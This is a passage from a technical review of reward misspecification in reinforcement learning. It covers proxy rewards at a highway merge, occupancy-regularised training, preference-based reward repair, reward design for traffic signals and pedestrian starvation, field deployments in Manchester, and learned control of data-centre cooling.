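The range of Hellinger distances did better on the speed proxy, and much better in the epidemic simulation, where it scored 88.1% while the mean Jensen-Shannon distance scored 45.2%. But it was the worst of the three on the other traffic tasks. Each detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and an operator would need labelled examples of bad policies to choose between them. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective, so that training removes the behaviour it flags. They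 warn that the detector would then have to withstand a policy being optimised against it.

### What counts as a reasonable proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how designers choose proxies. A designer pictures ordinary traffic, where higher speeds go with shorter trips, and picks speed because it tracks the goal there. The definition follows this reasoning. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. To calculate the correlation, take each reward function, subtract its average under the base policy and divide by its standard deviation there. If $Z$ is the rescaled true reward and $\tilde Z$ the rescaled proxy, the correlation is

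$$\rho = \sum_{s,a} \mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\,\tilde Z(s,a)\,Z(s,a),$$

where $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the base policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

This definition of reward hacking excludes two kinds of disappointing result. If the reward function was unrelated or opposed to the goal from the start, it was never a proxy, so bad behaviour under it results from a bad choice of reward. A policy that beats the base policy but falls far short of the best possible one is merely mediocre. The definition is also much looser than the ranking condition of Skalse and colleagues, because it allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches.

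By this definition, average speed is a reasonable proxy on the merge, since Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between it and the commute reward. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation on the same kind of road. Both findings can be right, because the correlation depends on which situations occur, and the policy determines that.

Laidlaw and colleagues used a base policy that imitates the Intelligent Driver Model. When cars drive this way, heavier traffic lowers speeds and lengthens trips. Pan and colleagues instead sampled from networks being trained on the speed proxy. If a network parks a car in some runs but not in others, the runs with the parked car can have higher speeds and longer commutes. The ten-car example had this pattern, so a sample mixing its two outcomes would show travel time rising with speed.

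The operator can expose the flaw in this proxy by comparing speeds with commute times, but only on runs of the learned policy. The same comparison in ordinary traffic would have been reassuring. The operator would also have to repeat it after any retraining that changes where the cars go.

### How far a policy can stray

If the correlation holds where the base policy goes, a policy that stays nearby should keep most of it. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee. They measure how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the base policy with the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures,

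$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

The chi-squared divergence is zero when the two policies visit every state equally often, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends time in states the base policy rarely visits. Suppose the base policy has a car stopped on the ramp 1% of the time. The divergence is about 0.8 for a new policy that does so 10% of the time and about 24 for one that does so half the time. The KL divergence, which is more common in machine learning, would rise only from 0.14 to 1.6. If the base policy never stopped a car there, the chi-squared divergence would be infinite for either new policy.

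Let $\Delta$ be the policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde\Delta$ its gain in proxy reward. Both use returns on the normalised scale (multiplied by $1-\gamma$), divided by the standard deviation of the reward in question under the base policy. The guarantee is

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}\right).$$

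The proof splits the rescaled proxy $\tilde Z$ into $\rho Z$, which varies with the true reward, and a remainder $\tilde Z - \rho Z$, whose variance under the base policy is $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The remainder can therefore contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy gain. The rest of the gain must come from $\rho\Delta$, and dividing by $\rho$ gives the bound.

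With a correlation of 0.8, the remainder has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.64} = 0.6$. If the proxy rises by one standard deviation at a divergence of 1, the remainder accounts for at most 0.6 of that gain, so the true reward has risen by at least $(1-0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the remainder could account for 1.2, more than the whole gain, so the bound falls to $-0.25$ and no longer guarantees any improvement.

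The gap between these two cases is small. The guarantee of improvement ends at a divergence of $1/0.36$, or about 2.8. The inequality also implies that a policy needs a divergence of at least 1 to gain a full standard deviation of proxy reward, so the bound can guarantee at most 0.5 for a gain of that size.

To use the bound, an operator needs to estimate $\rho$, which requires some measurements of the true reward. The operator can take these under the base policy, before anyone runs the new controller. A road authority, for example, could follow a sample of trips through ordinary traffic and measure how closely speed correlates with delay. The bound then applies to policies the authority has not yet tried.

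Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures rather than actions because small differences in action can add up. In their insulin simulation, one policy was slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, for a very broad class of divergences between action distributions, there are systems in which penalizing the divergence cannot rule out a loss of true reward. The Polynomaly detectors also compare actions, so they could miss this kind of slow drift.

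### Training with a penalty for unfamiliar situations

The bound leads to a training objective in which the policy maximises its proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ and $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A better proxy has a higher $\rho$, so it needs a smaller penalty.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measures exactly for a road with continuous positions and speeds, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between the measures with a second network, the discriminator. Their algorithm is called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), and each round of it has five steps.

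1. Run the current policy and the base policy in the simulator, and record the states and actions of both.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy produced each recorded state and action. If the training succeeds, its output $d(s,a)$ approximates $\log\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\right)$, which is high where the current policy goes more often than the base policy.
3. Estimate the divergence $\chi^2$ by averaging $e^{d(s,a)} - 1$ over the current policy's record.
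4. Subtract $\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\left(e^{d(s,a)} - 1\right)$ from each proxy reward in that record.
5. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards, then start again.

A car that waits on the ramp for minutes produces states that are rare under the base policy. The discriminator learns to recognise these states, and the penalty eventually outweighs the gain in speed. Because the penalty grows exponentially with $d$, a few odd states could outweigh everything else, so Laidlaw and colleagues cap it. They also drop the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate the divergence.

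On the merge, they began training from the base policy and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the median true reward in thousands, where values closer to zero are better.

| How the policy was obtained | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward with no penalty | −57.38 |
| Base policy, with no further training | −2.28 |
| Proxy with a chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 |
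| Proxy with a chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

The best occupancy penalty achieved about 84% of the improvement over the base policy that came from training on the true reward. The penalty on actions achieved about 73%, though it has no theoretical guarantee. On this road, most of the benefit seems to come from staying near the base policy in any sensible way. The form of the occupancy penalty also mattered. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared only the states visited, the chi-squared penalty gave −2.18, barely better than the base policy.

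These results use the best value of $\lambda$ in each row, which Laidlaw and colleagues found using the true reward. An operator who can't observe the true reward can't do that, and the choice of $\lambda$ greatly affects the results. The best occupancy result came with $\lambda = 0.00004$. At half that value, the median was still −1.35, but the standard deviation across the five training runs was about 30, so at least one of them must have gone badly wrong. At a quarter of the best value, the median was −54.35.

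A cautious choice is to set $\lambda$ to $\tilde\sigma$, which the operator can measure without knowing the true reward. Since $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ is never more than 1, the theory never requires a larger value. On the merge, $\tilde\sigma$ was 0.0002. Training with that value gave −1.85, about a third of the available improvement, and the results varied little between runs. An operator would probably accept a smaller gain to stay well away from the values at which the cars park.

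### Repairing the reward with comparisons

A penalty leaves the faulty reward in place and limits how far training can exploit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, change the reward itself. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), keeps the designer's proxy and adds a correction,

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s'),$$

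where $s'$ is the state that follows and $g$ is a neural network. At first $g$ is zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, runs it and the base policy several times, and asks an evaluator which run in each pair is better. It then refits $g$ to all the comparisons collected so far.

On the merge, the early pairs set a run in which the controlled cars block the ramp beside a run in which they drive roughly as people do. The proxy favours the blocked ramp and the evaluator favours the other run. To learn from this, the method uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options. The probability that the evaluator prefers run 1 to run 2 is

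$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(1)-\hat r(2))}},$$

where $\hat r(1)$ and $\hat r(2)$ are the total discounted rewards of the two runs. Training adjusts $g$ until the evaluator's actual choices become likely under this formula.

Many corrections would fit the same choices. The method could raise the reward for merging or lower it for blocking the ramp, and a correction could also spoil parts of the proxy that were fine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two terms to the training loss. The first keeps $g$ close to zero on both runs when the original proxy ranked the pair correctly. The second keeps $g$ close to zero on the preferred run when the proxy ranked the pair wrongly, so most of the correction lowers the reward of the rejected run. This assumes that proxies usually fail by overrating bad behaviour. The weight on both terms shrinks as the method collects more pairs that the proxy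 ranked correctly, so the data can override the assumption if it is wrong.

For the traffic task, each round used 19 runs of each policy and compared all $19 \times 19 = 361$ pairs between them. A program, rather than a person, made each choice by drawing at random from the Bradley-Terry model, using the true reward. At one minute per pair, a human evaluator would need about six hours per round. People might also judge differently from the program, since few could tell which of two ordinary merges had the shorter average commute, though anyone would object to a blocked ramp.

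The repaired reward led to better driving than the base policy, and after the first round none of the alternatives that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried did better. But the method's advantage was weaker on traffic than in the epidemic, the insulin simulation or a small grid world. After two corrections, it only matched a method that ignores the designer's proxy and learns a whole reward function from comparisons. Traffic was also the only environment where it did not significantly beat all the alternatives in any round, though with three training runs per method, small differences would be hard to detect. The traffic results therefore give little reason to prefer repairing a proxy over learning a reward from scratch, except that performance under the repaired reward was steadier from round to round.

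Training for longer on the finished reward was more encouraging, as it left the true reward on the merge the same or improved it. Pan and colleagues used longer training as one way to expose flaws in a proxy, so this result suggests that the correction had removed the incentive to block the ramp rather than just making it harder for a briefly trained policy to exploit. In the insulin simulation, however, longer training eventually made the patient's results worse.

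The true reward also influenced the set-up of this method, though less directly than in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the size of the correction network and its learning rate by testing them on a separate set of comparisons. That set included runs of a policy trained on the true reward, and an operator would have no such runs.

### When the base policy is the limit

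Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object that penalties of the kind Laidlaw and colleagues use, which keep a policy close to a base policy, may leave it mediocre if the base policy is mediocre. A strong penalty makes the new policy inherit the base policy's weaknesses, and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy again. If the base policy is poor, there may be no good penalty strength in between.

How much the base policy limits improvement varies with the system. On the merge, it was not much of a limit, because the penalised policy came close to the one trained on the true reward. It may have been more of a limit in the epidemic simulation, where the base policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that real governments had used. That base policy scored −12.26, the best penalised policy scored −10.24, and the policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, so the penalised policy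 achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. The bound also does not help when the improvement depends on something that the base policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct small systems in which a policy improves both rewards using only behaviour already found in the base policy, and the bound still cannot confirm the improvement.

The objection is weaker for shared infrastructure, because the base policy is often a controller that has run the system tolerably for years. An operator who replaces it usually has more to lose from a blocked ramp than from a missed improvement. The operator could also train in stages, using a penalised policy as the next base policy once it has run for a while and people have measured its true reward. The operator would then have to measure the correlation again, since the new policy visits different situations.

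Reward repair depends less on a good base policy, because that policy only has to supply runs that reveal the proxy's mistakes. The method matched or beat the alternatives even when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used an untrained, randomly initialised network as the base policy. However, no penalty constrains the new policy, so it can exploit any error in the reward that the comparisons have not yet exposed.

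Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the new policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the base policy. The proof assumes an evaluator who never makes a mistake and judges runs by how far each decision falls short of the best one available. It also assumes that the comparisons cover every run the two policies could produce. Nineteen runs of each policy can't do that on a road with continuous speeds, so the operator would still have to check the final policy on runs that nobody has compared.

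## Traffic signals and the choice of what to count

A signal controller has less freedom than the cars at the highway merge, because it can only choose which road users get a green light and for how long. Giving one road a green light means holding another at red, so the reward function largely determines who waits, and road users it gives too little weight may wait indefinitely.

### How a learned signal works

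Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, trained controllers on a simulation of a four-armed junction in Greater Manchester, England. Every 0.6 seconds, each controller receives data on how full each lane is, whether a pedestrian has pressed the button, and which lights are green. It keeps the last 20 readings, which cover 12 seconds.

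Engineers group the movements that can safely share a green light into stages (called phases in much of the American literature). The Manchester junction has one stage for the north-south road, one for the east-west road, one that stops all vehicles so pedestrians can cross, and a short transitional stage for right turns. The learned controller only requests a stage. A conventional signal controller carries out the request within its own rules, which include a minimum green time, a safe gap between conflicting greens, and a list of permitted changes.

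Once the minimum green time has passed, the learned controller decides every 0.6 seconds whether to extend the current stage or request another. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton set no maximum green time, so that the controller could learn the best length. Its deep Q-network estimates the discounted total reward that would follow from each possible stage, and the controller picks the stage with the highest estimate.

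Studies usually compare reinforcement learning controllers with two older kinds of signal control. Fixed-time signals repeat a plan based on past traffic counts, and actuated signals follow written rules, such as extending a green light as long as a detector still registers cars.

### What the usual rewards count

Drivers mostly care about travel time, but it makes a poor reward for a single junction. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) explains that travel time also depends on things the signal doesn't control, such as how fast cars go on an empty road, and that the controller rarely knows where each car is heading. Researchers therefore base the reward on something they can measure near the junction.

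In the table, $q_l$ is the queue in lane $l$, $s_{\max}$ is the speed limit and $\delta$ is the length of a time step. For each vehicle $v$, $\tau_v$ is the time it has spent stopped since the last decision, $s_v$ is its speed and $e_v$ is the rate at which it emits CO2. $N$ is the number of vehicles that have cleared the junction since the last decision, $n$ is the number still near it, and $x_l$ and $x_m$ measure how full the lanes into and out of the junction are. The exact formulas vary between papers.

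| Reward | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | $-\sum_l q_l$ | How long each car has waited, and cars that crawl without stopping |
| Waiting time | $-\sum_v \tau_v$ | Time lost in slowing down and speeding up |
| Delay | $-\sum_v \sum_t \delta\,(1 - s_v/s_{\max})$ | How the delay divides between drivers |
| Average speed | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_v s_v/s_{\max}$ | How long the slowest cars have been stuck |
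| Throughput | $N$ | Everybody still waiting |
| Pressure | $-\sum_{(l,m)} \lvert x_l - x_m \rvert$ | Waiting times, and cars that are about to arrive |
| Emissions | $-\sum_v e_v$ | Travel time |

The first two rewards are closely related. If the controller decides at equal intervals, adding up the queue lengths over time gives the total waiting time. Three cars that each wait 20 seconds add 60 car-seconds to that total, as does one car that waits a minute, so neither reward distinguishes a long wait for one driver from short waits for several.

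Some designers combined several measures, hoping that each would capture what the others missed. In *IntelliLight*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2018) used a weighted sum of six terms: queue length, delay, waiting time, light changes, the number of vehicles that got through and their travel time. They still had to choose five relative weights, however. They tested the controller on traffic data from surveillance cameras and criticised earlier studies for comparing rewards without examining the resulting policies.

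*PressLight* (2019) replaced the sum with a single term, pressure. It argued that rewards put together by intuition slowed learning and made performance very sensitive to the settings. The term comes from max pressure control, an existing method in transport research that gives the green to movements with many cars behind the light and few beyond it. The controller therefore earns little reward for sending cars into a road that is already full.

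A single-term reward needs no weights but still leaves things out. *FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a junction whose pressure is 2 if the controller counts only current traffic and 5 if it also counts vehicles about to arrive. Pressure also requires sensors on the roads leading away from the junction, so Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) left it out of their comparison at the Manchester junction in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*.

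That comparison covered only vehicles and judged every controller by average waiting time. In light traffic, the choice of reward made little difference. Drivers waited an average of 6.1 seconds under a speed reward scaled by demand, 6.6 under queue length and 7.2 under the change in stopped time. With slightly more traffic than the junction can serve, the waits were 14.3, 16.2 and 29.2 seconds, so a test run only in light traffic would miss most of the difference. For every reward, these times are better than a typical training run would give, because Cabrejas Egea and colleagues trained ten controllers for each and reported the best.

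Average speed did well here, although it failed badly on the merge. One likely reason is that both roads at this junction carry a lot of traffic, so the controller can't raise the average by holding back just a few cars.

### Rewarding lower emissions

Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, found that rewarding low CO2 was a worse way to cut CO2 at junctions than rewarding speed.

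They simulated a crossing of two roads. Every five seconds the controller chose which road had the green, with two seconds of yellow at each change. The controller observed the positions and speeds of cars in segments of about eight metres. In one scenario, traffic stayed constant at the junction's capacity, and in the other it varied and temporarily exceeded capacity. The simulator calculated CO2 emissions using a standard emission model.

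Schumacher and colleagues trained controllers on different rewards and calculated how closely each reward tracked emissions during training. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares runs in pairs. A value of −1 means that whenever one run had a higher reward than another, it also had lower emissions.

| Reward | Correlation with CO2 | Effect of training on CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | −1.00 | Fell during the first simulated hour, then stayed fairly high |
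| High speed | −0.83 | Fell to a low level |
| Short queues | −0.36 | Fell somewhat, then stuck |
| Little braking | +0.51 | Did not fall |
| Short queues and little braking | −0.89 | Fell to the lowest level |

The correlation in the first row is perfect by definition, since the reward is the emissions with the sign reversed. The problem was that the controller failed to learn how to earn the reward, not that the reward differed from the goal. Schumacher and colleagues call a reward expressive if it tracks the goal, and informative if training on it gets close to the best score that any of their controllers reached. The emission reward was expressive but not informative. A test that checks only correlation with the true reward, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues propose for proxies, would have ranked it first.

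Schumacher and colleagues offer two explanations. Many things outside the signal's control affect emissions, so it is hard to tell which decision caused a change. The controller also settled on a policy very early, as if it had fitted itself to the first hour of data.

The training settings probably contributed as well. A deep Q-network estimates future rewards with an older copy of itself. Schumacher and colleagues refreshed this copy every 10,000 steps, but training lasted only 21,800 steps in their experiments on weights. Until the first refresh, the estimates came from an untrained network, so the controller could learn little beyond the reward for the next five seconds. When a light turns green, the queued cars burn more fuel as they accelerate, and the saving comes later. A controller that is rewarded for low emissions and learns only from the next few seconds can therefore earn more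 reward by leaving the cars standing. A speed reward is much easier for such a controller to learn from, because speed improves within seconds of a green light. Cars standing at a red light also don't brake, which might explain why the braking reward failed. Longer training runs could easily test this explanation.

Combining two rewards that did poorly alone gave the best results. Schumacher and colleagues tried nine mixtures of queue length and braking, training six controllers on each, and equal weights gave the lowest emissions in both scenarios. But mixing queue length with speed helped only when the weight on queues was close to zero. The researchers write that they cannot yet predict which combinations will work, so a designer has to train controllers on each mixture and measure the result.

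All of this happened at one small junction with simulated exhaust. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), which describes a more recent controller, uses its simulated emissions only to compare controllers, because a model's figures don't show how many grams a real junction would save.

### The car on the side street

A controller can leave one car waiting forever even if its reward function counts every car equally. Suppose a main road carries 40 cars a minute, one car waits on a side street, and the reward each second is minus the number of cars waiting. The controller has to stop the main road for 15 seconds to let the side-street car out.

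Ten cars will have queued on the main road by the end of the stop. Their waiting, counted second by second, will total 70 car-seconds, or 43 if the controller discounts future waiting by a factor of 0.95 per second. If one car a second then leaves the queue while others keep arriving, the queue takes another 30 seconds to clear, and the stop causes a total of 225 car-seconds of waiting, or 90 after discounting.

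Leaving the side-street car where it is costs one car-second every second, for ever. The discounted total is

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is only 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$. The controller gets a higher return by never serving the side street. About five cars would have to be waiting there before a stop paid off.

| Discount factor per second | Cost of stopping the main road | Cost of never serving the side street | Better choice |
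|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90 | 20 | Never serve it |
| 0.995 | 204 | 200 | Almost a tie |
| 0.999 | 221 | 1,000 | Serve it |

The three rows have the same road, cars and reward function, and differ only in the discount factor. Changing it reverses the treatment of the driver on the side street. Programmers usually set the discount factor along with technical settings such as the learning rate, but here it determines how much a long wait matters, so it is as much a part of the specification as the reward function. A low value is a form of scope misspecification because the return covers too short a time.

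The effect of the discount factor depends on the interval between decisions. Schumacher and colleagues used 0.99 per five-second decision, so the penalty for leaving a car waiting forever would be at most $5/(1-0.99) = 500$ car-seconds. The Manchester simulations used 0.8. While the controller keeps extending a green every 0.6 seconds, the penalty is at most $0.6/(1-0.8) = 3$ car-seconds.

Raising the discount factor increases the total penalty for leaving a car waiting, but can also make training slower and less stable. A designer could instead add a penalty every second for each car's total wait so far. The penalty for the side-street car would then keep growing until it exceeded the penalty for any stop. This works only if the controller can observe how long the car has waited. The Manchester controller receives only 12 seconds of history, so it can't distinguish a car that arrived 15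 seconds ago from one that arrived ten minutes ago.

A waiting limit, enforced outside the learned policy, is simpler. If the rules guaranteed the side street a green every 90 seconds, each stop would cause 225 car-seconds of delay on the main road. About 60 cars use the main road in that time, so the average delay would be just under four seconds per car. An auditor can check for starvation by placing one car on the side street in a simulator, keeping the main road busy and timing the wait.

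### Pedestrians, buses and ambulances

At the simulated Manchester junction, pedestrians were the ones left waiting. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton tested 30 rewards that combined a vehicle term and a pedestrian term. The table shows average waits at ordinary traffic levels for some of these rewards and for an actuated controller commonly used in Britain.

| Reward or rule | Weight on pedestrians | Vehicle wait (seconds) | Pedestrian wait (seconds) |
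|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 50% | 6.4 | 849.5 |
| Delay | 80% | 8.4 | 46.8 |
| Delay | 95% | 7.9 | 26.2 |
| Throughput | 50% | 18.7 | 23.6 |
| Throughput | 95% | 26.3 | 101.1 |
| Queue length | 50% | 7.9 | 16.5 |
| Average speed, with a penalty for pedestrians waiting | 50% | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Actuated control | None | 10.6 | 38.4 |

The first row has one of the lowest vehicle waits in the experiment, so someone who looked only at the vehicle column might choose it. Its pedestrian wait was 849.5 seconds at all three traffic levels that Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton tried. Each simulation lasted 1,800 seconds, and people who arrived at random and never crossed would have waited about half that long on average by the end. The figure therefore almost certainly means that nobody crossed, and a longer simulation would have produced a longer wait.

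Raising the weight on pedestrians from 50% to 95% delayed drivers by about a second and a half and saved pedestrians nearly 14 minutes. But with the throughput reward, the same change made pedestrians wait four times as long. Weights that suit one traffic level may also fail at another. Under the delay reward with 95% on pedestrians, their wait rose from 26 to 47 seconds when the junction was overloaded.

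Queue length and average speed needed no such tuning. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton suggest this is because both are snapshots taken at the moment of decision, whereas waiting and delay accumulate between decisions. Discounting may make the difference larger. A switch to the pedestrian stage counts as one decision, however many seconds it lasts, and a waiting-time reward penalizes that decision for all the waiting that drivers do in the meantime. Each extension of the green for cars is penalized for only 0.6 seconds of the pedestrian's wait, and with discounting these penalties can never add up to more than three seconds. A snapshot reward uses one measurement for either kind of decision.

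The controller also detected pedestrians only through the push button, so it could not tell one person from a crowd. Older signals have even less information. In *Embracing machine learning to keep us all moving*, a 2019 post on the UK government's Industrial Strategy blog, Vivacity, which supplied the Manchester sensors, complained that existing signals respond to "lumps of metal". They may miss a cyclist, who has too little metal to detect, and may count a bus with 40 passengers the same as a car with one.

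Some recent studies include these users in the reward. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one system for both pedestrians and vehicles along a simulated corridor of eight signals. In a master's thesis from Munich, *Implementation of An Urban Traffic Signal Control Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Nabizada (2025) penalises queues and gives buses extra weight. In simulation, the controller reduced average delay and waiting for every kind of traffic compared with fixed-time control, although it could detect vehicles only within 70 metres. Someone still has to choose the extra weight for buses. It could be based on the number of passengers, but a city that wants to draw people out of their cars might set it higher.

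Reward weights are a poor way to handle ambulances, because ambulances appear rarely in training and the controller should not weigh an ambulance's delay against the length of a queue. Many cities already have a separate rule that gives an approaching emergency vehicle the green, and that rule can override a learned controller.

### Live junctions

Most work on learned junction control from 2025 and 2026 still uses simulators, though the simulations have become more realistic. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier studies almost always simplified the signal plans, for example by fixing the order or length of the stages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes a controller that uses the full eight-phase arrangement of American field equipment. At one simulated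 junction, it reduced average delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the movement, compared with well-tuned actuated control. According to *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026), controllers must still be able to handle traffic levels absent from their training, and adapt to new road networks without starting from scratch, before they can be deployed.

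The best-documented live trials began in Greater Manchester in 2020, and both Manchester papers state that controllers like theirs later managed real traffic. Intelligent Transport reported in *Transport for Greater Manchester roll out AI controlled traffic junctions* (2020) that the first junction went live early that year and three neighbouring junctions in Salford followed in September. VivaCity confirms that the product in these trials, Smart Junctions, uses reinforcement learning. The trials covered 15 junctions over four years, according to Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local government digital programme. Those junctions are a small part of the region's network. A manager at the transport authority told CiTTi Magazine, in *Green means go*, that more than 1,000 of its junctions run on SCOOT or MOVA, two adaptive systems whose basic logic is decades old.

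Fang and Sadeh, in *Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, write that to their knowledge nobody has deployed reinforcement learning at traffic signals. The Manchester trials contradict this, but the four obstacles they identify are still reasonable: unreliable detectors, unreliable communication between junctions, the mixture of road users, and the need for authorities to check and adjust what the controller does. On the last point, *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (2019) argues that a controller based on a deep neural network has little practical use, and proposes a readable policy instead. In the paper's simulation of a real junction, one version of this policy was competitive with actuated control after a single training run.

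In the Manchester papers' design, the main safeguard is the conventional signal controller, which applies its own rules whatever the network requests. These rules protect people from collisions but not from endless waiting, because the papers describe no maximum green time. An operator who wants to prevent endless waiting has to add that limit to the controller's rules.

Evidence of benefit is limited. Connecting Cambridgeshire reports a 23% reduction in journey times at one Salford junction in 2021. VivaCity gives 23% as an average from its real-world trials. Its symposium paper, quoted in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, claims improvements of up to 30%. These figures seem to come from the company that sells the system. The pandemic was also changing traffic from month to month in 2021, so a comparison of journey times depends heavily on the dates chosen.

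A later pilot in Cambridge compared Smart Junctions with a harder baseline, a MOVA system that engineers had recently recalibrated, and journey times for motor traffic were similar. *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021) had found a slight advantage over MOVA at a simple simulated junction and a larger one at a complex junction. Part of the advantage in simulation may therefore disappear on the street, or may reflect how well the older system was tuned. VivaCity's chief executive emphasised a different benefit in Cambridge, that the sensors detect pedestrians and cyclists better than traditional equipment, which makes it possible to give them priority. Better detection could also help a controller that does not use reinforcement learning.

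Deployed "AI" traffic signals do not always use reinforcement learning. The system that San Anselmo, California, switched on in August 2025 runs up to ten traffic simulations a second and picks the best plan from an approved list, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). Its reported 30% reduction in time spent in traffic is therefore not evidence about learned policies.

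The largest recent road deployment of reinforcement learning in these sources controls speed-limit signs rather than junctions. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 learned controllers on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, the highway where the CIRCLES cars drove. The system went live in March 2024 and made about 35 million decisions in six months. Preliminary data show a 26% lower crash rate. Unlike a bad speed limit, which still leaves traffic moving, a bad signal policy can hold one street at red.

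## Cooling plants with energy as the reward and safety as constraints

Saving energy is an unusually good objective to reward. A meter records energy use every few minutes, the operator pays for each unit, and nobody wants to use energy for its own sake. But a controller rewarded only for saving energy would earn the most reward by shutting down the plant and letting the building warm up. Engineers who run learned controllers on live cooling plants have therefore kept energy as the reward and treated temperatures, pressures and equipment ratings as constraints. They then have to determine what the limits should be and whether the controller will stay within them.

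### From recommendations to direct control at Google

The system that Google built with its AI laboratory DeepMind to help cool its data centres at first only recommended settings, and staff decided whether to apply them. Evans and Gao (2016) announced the result in the title of their post, *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that staff learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that applying its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google therefore let the next version set the equipment itself.

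Every five minutes, the 2018 system reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies its safety constraints. Gasparik and colleagues describe eight safety mechanisms. One removes any action that the system can't rate with enough confidence. Another checks each action twice, first in the cloud against limits defined by the operators and then at the data centre against the local control system's own limits. Operators can also switch from AI control back to the on-site rules at any time. At first, Google kept the system within a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings.

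The reported saving in energy per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. The baseline was the plant's earlier record rather than the old rules running in the same weeks, so changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the improvement. The 40% figure from 2016 has drawn stronger objections. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, cite Lazic and colleagues (2018), who criticised the figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Lazic and colleagues documented a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres using model predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to plan a short way ahead, applies the first step and then plans again.

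Researchers disagree about whether Google's system used reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count the system as a confirmed case unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. But Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), most of them at DeepMind and Google, write in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm is "similar" to the one in Google's data centres.

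Both positions are understandable because reinforcement learning and predictive control are similar here. Luo and colleagues' networks predict only 15 minutes ahead, and a search then picks the best action, much as a predictive controller would. They call it reinforcement learning because each day's control supplies the data for the next day's policy. Google announced that its system improved with more data, which is consistent with the same loop but doesn't establish that Google used it.

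### The chiller plant and its reward

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. They tested their controller, BCOOLER, on two live cooling plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

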